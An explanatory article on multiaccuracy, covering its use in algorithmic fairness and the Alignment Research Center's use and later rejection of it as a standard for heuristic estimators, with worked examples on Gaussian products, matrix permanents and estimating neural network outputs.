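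E[(p₁ − p₂)(y − p₁)] = 0 and E[(p₁ − p₂)(y − p₂)] = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives E[(p₁ − p₂)²] = 0, so the models must agree. With a tolerance of τ, their average squared difference is at most 2τ. Multiaccuracy is enough for this if C contains the test p₁ − p₂.

### Legitimate and illegitimate causes

Accurate records can still reflect unfair treatment. Suppose two firms predict which new employees will succeed. At both, 40 percent of people who have taken a career break succeed, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. At the first firm, people returning from a break lack recent training the job requires. At the second, managers give them worse assignments. If the two firms' data are otherwise the same, a predictor that passes either requirement at one firm also passes it at the other.

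Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit this criticism to Kilbertus and colleagues and accept that it applies to multicalibration, which depends only on the joint distribution of features, predictions and outcomes. Multicalibration does not improve on multiaccuracy here, because the model computes its predictions from features already in the data.

They again reply that multicalibration addresses only discrimination that arises during learning. Telling the two firms apart requires other evidence, such as whether success rates change when managers assign work differently. If the rates do change, the second firm can assign work differently instead of trying to correct its predictions.

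## How does alignment research use multiaccuracy for heuristic estimators?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems safe, wanted a standard for algorithms that estimate mathematical quantities too hard to compute exactly. This problem involves no subgroups of people, but ARC tried multiaccuracy as the standard before rejecting it in 2024.

### Estimates from arguments that fall short of proof

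Mathematicians often estimate quantities they cannot compute. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues give an example about prime numbers in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). Near e^1,000,000,000, roughly one whole number in a billion is prime, so a trillion consecutive numbers there should include about 1,000 primes. Proving that the count lies between 500 and 2,000 might take an impossibly long computation.

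*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed the heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that would reason in this way. It takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). Like a proof checker, it uses the arguments it is given and does not look for its own. By default it treats quantities as independent, so it estimates E[AB] as E[A]E[B] until an argument shows that A and B are related.

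ARC hopes to use heuristic estimators to understand neural networks. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the probability of catastrophe by running the network on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs. If an argument shows that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses this example to explain why knowing a network's structure can help.

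### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without computing any roots, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. An argument that computes √101 shows that its sixth decimal digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. A second argument shows that the digit for √102 is 4, which lowers the estimate back to 90. After all 20 arguments, one for each root, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

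Before seeing the first argument, the estimator should not expect its estimate to rise or fall. If it did, it should already have changed the estimate. Christiano and colleagues call this the principle of unpredictable errors. They first tried to express it as

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ contains only some of the arguments in Π. In words, an estimator that knows only Π′ should expect the additional arguments to leave its estimate unchanged on average.

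This condition has two drawbacks. An algorithm could satisfy it by recognizing expressions of this form and returning the required answer, without reasoning well about anything else. The condition also concerns the estimator's estimate of its own output, so it gives little guidance to someone still designing the estimator. Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced that self-estimate with the average error over a distribution D of expressions.

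### Accuracy with respect to X

An estimator f is X-accurate over D if

E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0, with Y drawn from D.

Here X is a quantity that is easy to compute from the expression. If X = 1, the condition is 1-accuracy, which requires the average estimate to equal the average true value. If X = f(Y), the condition is self-accuracy. When the average error is zero, self-accuracy requires the error to be uncorrelated with the estimate. An estimator is multiaccurate over a set S if it is X-accurate for every X in S.

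Christiano and colleagues take the name "multiaccuracy" from the fairness literature, and their condition has the same form as the original with zero tolerance. They call X a "predictor", the statistical term for an input to a regression, but it serves as a test function.

| Predictions about people | Estimates of mathematical quantities |
|---|---|
| A person with features x | An expression Y |
| The outcome y | The value of Y |
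| The predictor p(x) | The estimator f(Y) |
| A subgroup or test function c(x) | A quantity X |
| The population | The distribution D |

For example, let D give equal weight to the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 1 to 10,000, and let the estimator return 4.5 for each. Let X be 1 for perfect squares and 0 otherwise. Perfect squares make up 1 percent of the integers, and their roots have only zeros after the decimal point. The average of X times the error is therefore −0.045, so the estimator is not X-accurate. Given an argument that these roots are whole numbers, the estimator should return 0 for them.

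Each of these expressions fixes the value of Y, so the estimate is uncertain only because the estimator has not done the full calculation. There are no hidden features or random outcomes, as there are with a lender's applicants.

ARC describes an X-accurate estimator as having "the right amount of X", because adding any multiple of X would not reduce its expected squared error. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables. The estimator f = 3c₂ is 1-accurate and self-accurate, but it is not c₁-accurate, since E[(Y − f)c₁] = E[2c₁ · c₁] = 2, and adding 2c₁ to f gives Y exactly.

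### Self-accuracy is much weaker than calibration

As with predictions about people, calibration makes the error orthogonal to every function of the estimate. Self-accuracy requires this only for the estimate itself.

Suppose an estimator returns 10 for half of all expressions and 20 for the rest, and the true values average 14 in the first half and 18 in the second. The average errors, true value minus estimate, are +4 and −2. Weighted by the estimates, they sum to 10 × 4 − 20 × 2 = 0, so the estimator is self-accurate, even though neither estimate matches the average true value for its half and the estimates are too low by 1 on average.

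Also requiring 1-accuracy would rule this out. The two conditions together imply calibration when there are only two distinct estimates, but not when there are three. In the next example, the three estimates are equally common.

| Estimate | Average true value | Error | Error × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | +5 | +50 |
| 20 | 10 | −10 | −200 |
| 30 | 35 | +5 | +150 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 |

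This estimator is 1-accurate and self-accurate, yet expressions with an estimate of 20 have smaller values on average than those with an estimate of 10. Replacing each estimate with the average true value would lower the mean squared error by 50. Together, 1-accuracy and self-accuracy are the same as degree 2 of low-degree multicalibration with the whole population as the only group.

Self-accuracy still catches some errors that other tests miss. Adding independent, mean-zero noise to an estimator does not change whether it is 1-accurate, but it makes a self-accurate estimator fail self-accuracy by the variance of the noise. Self-accuracy also detects estimates on the wrong scale. In the example with c₁ and c₂, the estimator 6c₂ fails, and halving it gives the self-accurate estimator 3c₂.

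### Products of normal variables

Christiano and colleagues tested these ideas on two problems. One was to estimate the expected product of n jointly normal variables with means of zero. For four variables, the answer is

Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₃, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)Cov(Z₂, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₄)Cov(Z₂, Z₃).

In general, the sum has one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, so 20 variables give 654,729,075 terms. Computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

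But some partial sums are easy to compute. If the 20 variables form five blocks of four and pairs never cross blocks, there are 3⁵ = 243 terms, and their total is the product of five three-term sums. Christiano and colleagues use such partial sums as the quantities X and draw the covariances independently from a standard normal distribution. Each partial sum is a 1-accurate and self-accurate estimator on its own, because the terms it leaves out are uncorrelated with the terms it includes.

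Combining two partial sums is harder because finding the best weights requires knowing how many terms the sums share. If each sum has 100 terms and they share none, the best linear combination gives both a weight of 1. If they share 50, both weights fall to 2/3.

The paper proves that counting the overlap is #P-hard. Given any logical formula, the proof constructs two partial sums. The terms of the first represent assignments of true or false to the variables, and the terms of the second represent ways of satisfying the individual clauses. The terms the two sums share correspond exactly to the assignments that satisfy the whole formula.

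Auditing subgroups is hard because the classes are too large to search, but here two tests are enough. A lender can estimate the correlation between two subgroups from a modest sample because membership is always 0 or 1, but products of normal variables can be extremely large. For example, the square of a product of 20 independent standard normal variables has a mean of 1 but a variance of about 3.5 billion, so estimating that mean with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 350 billion samples.

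Sampling terms works better for the partial sums. An algorithm can draw random terms from one sum and check how many also appear in the other. Christiano and colleagues prove that this gives an approximately multiaccurate estimator, but it can take exponential time when the sums are nearly identical. They believe ridge regression would avoid the exponential running time but might lose self-accuracy. The theorem leaves open whether a nonlinear combination could be both accurate and fast, though they conjecture that none exists.

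### Permanents

The other problem was to estimate the permanent of an n × n matrix. Each way of choosing n entries, with one from each row and one from each column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these n! products. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc.

Christiano and colleagues consider three estimates, each equal to n! times the average product of n entries chosen under a different rule. The row estimate uses one entry from each row, whatever its column, and the column estimate uses one entry from each column, whatever its row. The matrix estimate uses any n entries, with repeats allowed.

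Regression can combine all three into a multiaccurate and self-accurate estimator. For 3 × 3 matrices with independent standard normal entries, it gives

0.872 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.298 × matrix estimate.

The last weight is negative because the row and column estimates both contain the information in the matrix estimate, so adding them counts it twice.

Another way to combine the estimates is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix estimate. This scales the matrix estimate by one correction factor for the rows and another for the columns. The table compares the two methods on three matrices.

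| Rows of the matrix | True permanent | Row, column and matrix estimates | Regression | Multiplicative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), (1,1,1), (1,1,1) | 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 8.7 | 6 |
| (1,1,2), (2,2,4), (3,3,6) | 72 | 85.3, 96, 113.8 | 124.3 | 72 |
| (1,1,0), (1,1,0), (0,0,0) | 0 | 0, 0, 0.53 | −0.16 | 0 |

For the first matrix, all three estimates are exactly right, but regression combines them into an estimate of 8.7. For the last, it returns a negative number, although a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. Christiano and colleagues accept that an estimator may make such a mistake at first, but they think it should be able to correct the mistake once it is given an argument for why the estimate is wrong. They know of no natural way to do this while keeping the accuracy properties. Returning a fixed number for every nonnegative matrix might work, but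 it would ignore the three estimates.

The multiplicative estimate is right for all three matrices, but it is not always exact, and it fails the accuracy conditions. Across the 15 nonzero 2 × 2 matrices of zeros and ones, the permanent averages 0.53, while the multiplicative estimate averages 0.44. Multiplying every estimate by 1.22 would correct the average, but the estimate for the matrix of four ones, which is already exact, would become too high.

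### Why Christiano and colleagues rejected accuracy

They conclude that accuracy does not adequately express the principle of unpredictable errors. Accuracy seems too hard to compute even in simple problems, and because it concerns sums of errors, it excludes a reasonable multiplicative estimator. They consider the choice of the distribution D perhaps the greatest limitation. A lender can use the population it expects to lend to, but a single matrix does not come with a population. Regression does badly in the table because its weights suit matrices whose entries average zero, and these matrices have no negative entries. A distribution of positive matrices would give different weights.

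Some objections to accuracy are weaker than others. The hardness proof covers only linear combinations, and the argument about permanents depends partly on which estimators seem natural. The objection that accuracy depends on D is harder to answer. Requiring calibration instead would not help, because calibration also depends on D and implies both 1-accuracy and self-accuracy. Christiano and colleagues still expect a good estimator to satisfy some formal version of the principle, but they have none to propose.

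### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a different standard, which it calls the matching sampling principle. ARC says its earlier work had "no particular benchmark" for deciding whether an estimator was good enough. Under the new standard, an estimator gets as much time as 1/ε² runs of a network would take, and its mean squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. Averaging 1/ε² random runs would achieve the same error. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of this term.

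A small squared error also limits every accuracy error, just as a predictor close to p* must be nearly multicalibrated. An estimator that meets the new standard is therefore approximately X-accurate for every X of moderate size, so nobody has to choose a list of tests. But the standard still averages errors over a distribution of problems, so it only partly avoids the objection to D.

ARC's later *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* returns to permanents. It notes that matching the accuracy of sampling is trivial when each matrix entry is randomly +1 or −1, because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated. For a 10 × 10 matrix, always estimating the average of the 3,628,800 terms as zero gives a mean squared error of about 0.0000003, while sampling 1,000 terms gives about 0.001. ARC's method still does worse than sampling when the entries are 0 or 1.

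That method multiplies the factors of a product one at a time. After each step, it simplifies the result by keeping only the part that a chosen set of functions can represent. This simplification is an orthogonal projection, so its error is uncorrelated with every function in the set. Each simplified result is therefore multiaccurate with respect to those functions, although ARC no longer uses multiaccuracy to judge the final estimate.

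The clearest success so far is for neural networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. For networks of fixed depth with n units per layer, they prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small ε. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and a standard non-polynomial activation function, their algorithms beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and their advantage was larger for rarer events.

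ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for research competitions, also ran a public contest to estimate the behaviour of networks from their weights. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units and stopped accepting submissions on 17 October 2026. For each network, entrants could use as much computation as roughly 65,000 ordinary runs would take.

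Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that an estimator for random weights does not account for. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate.
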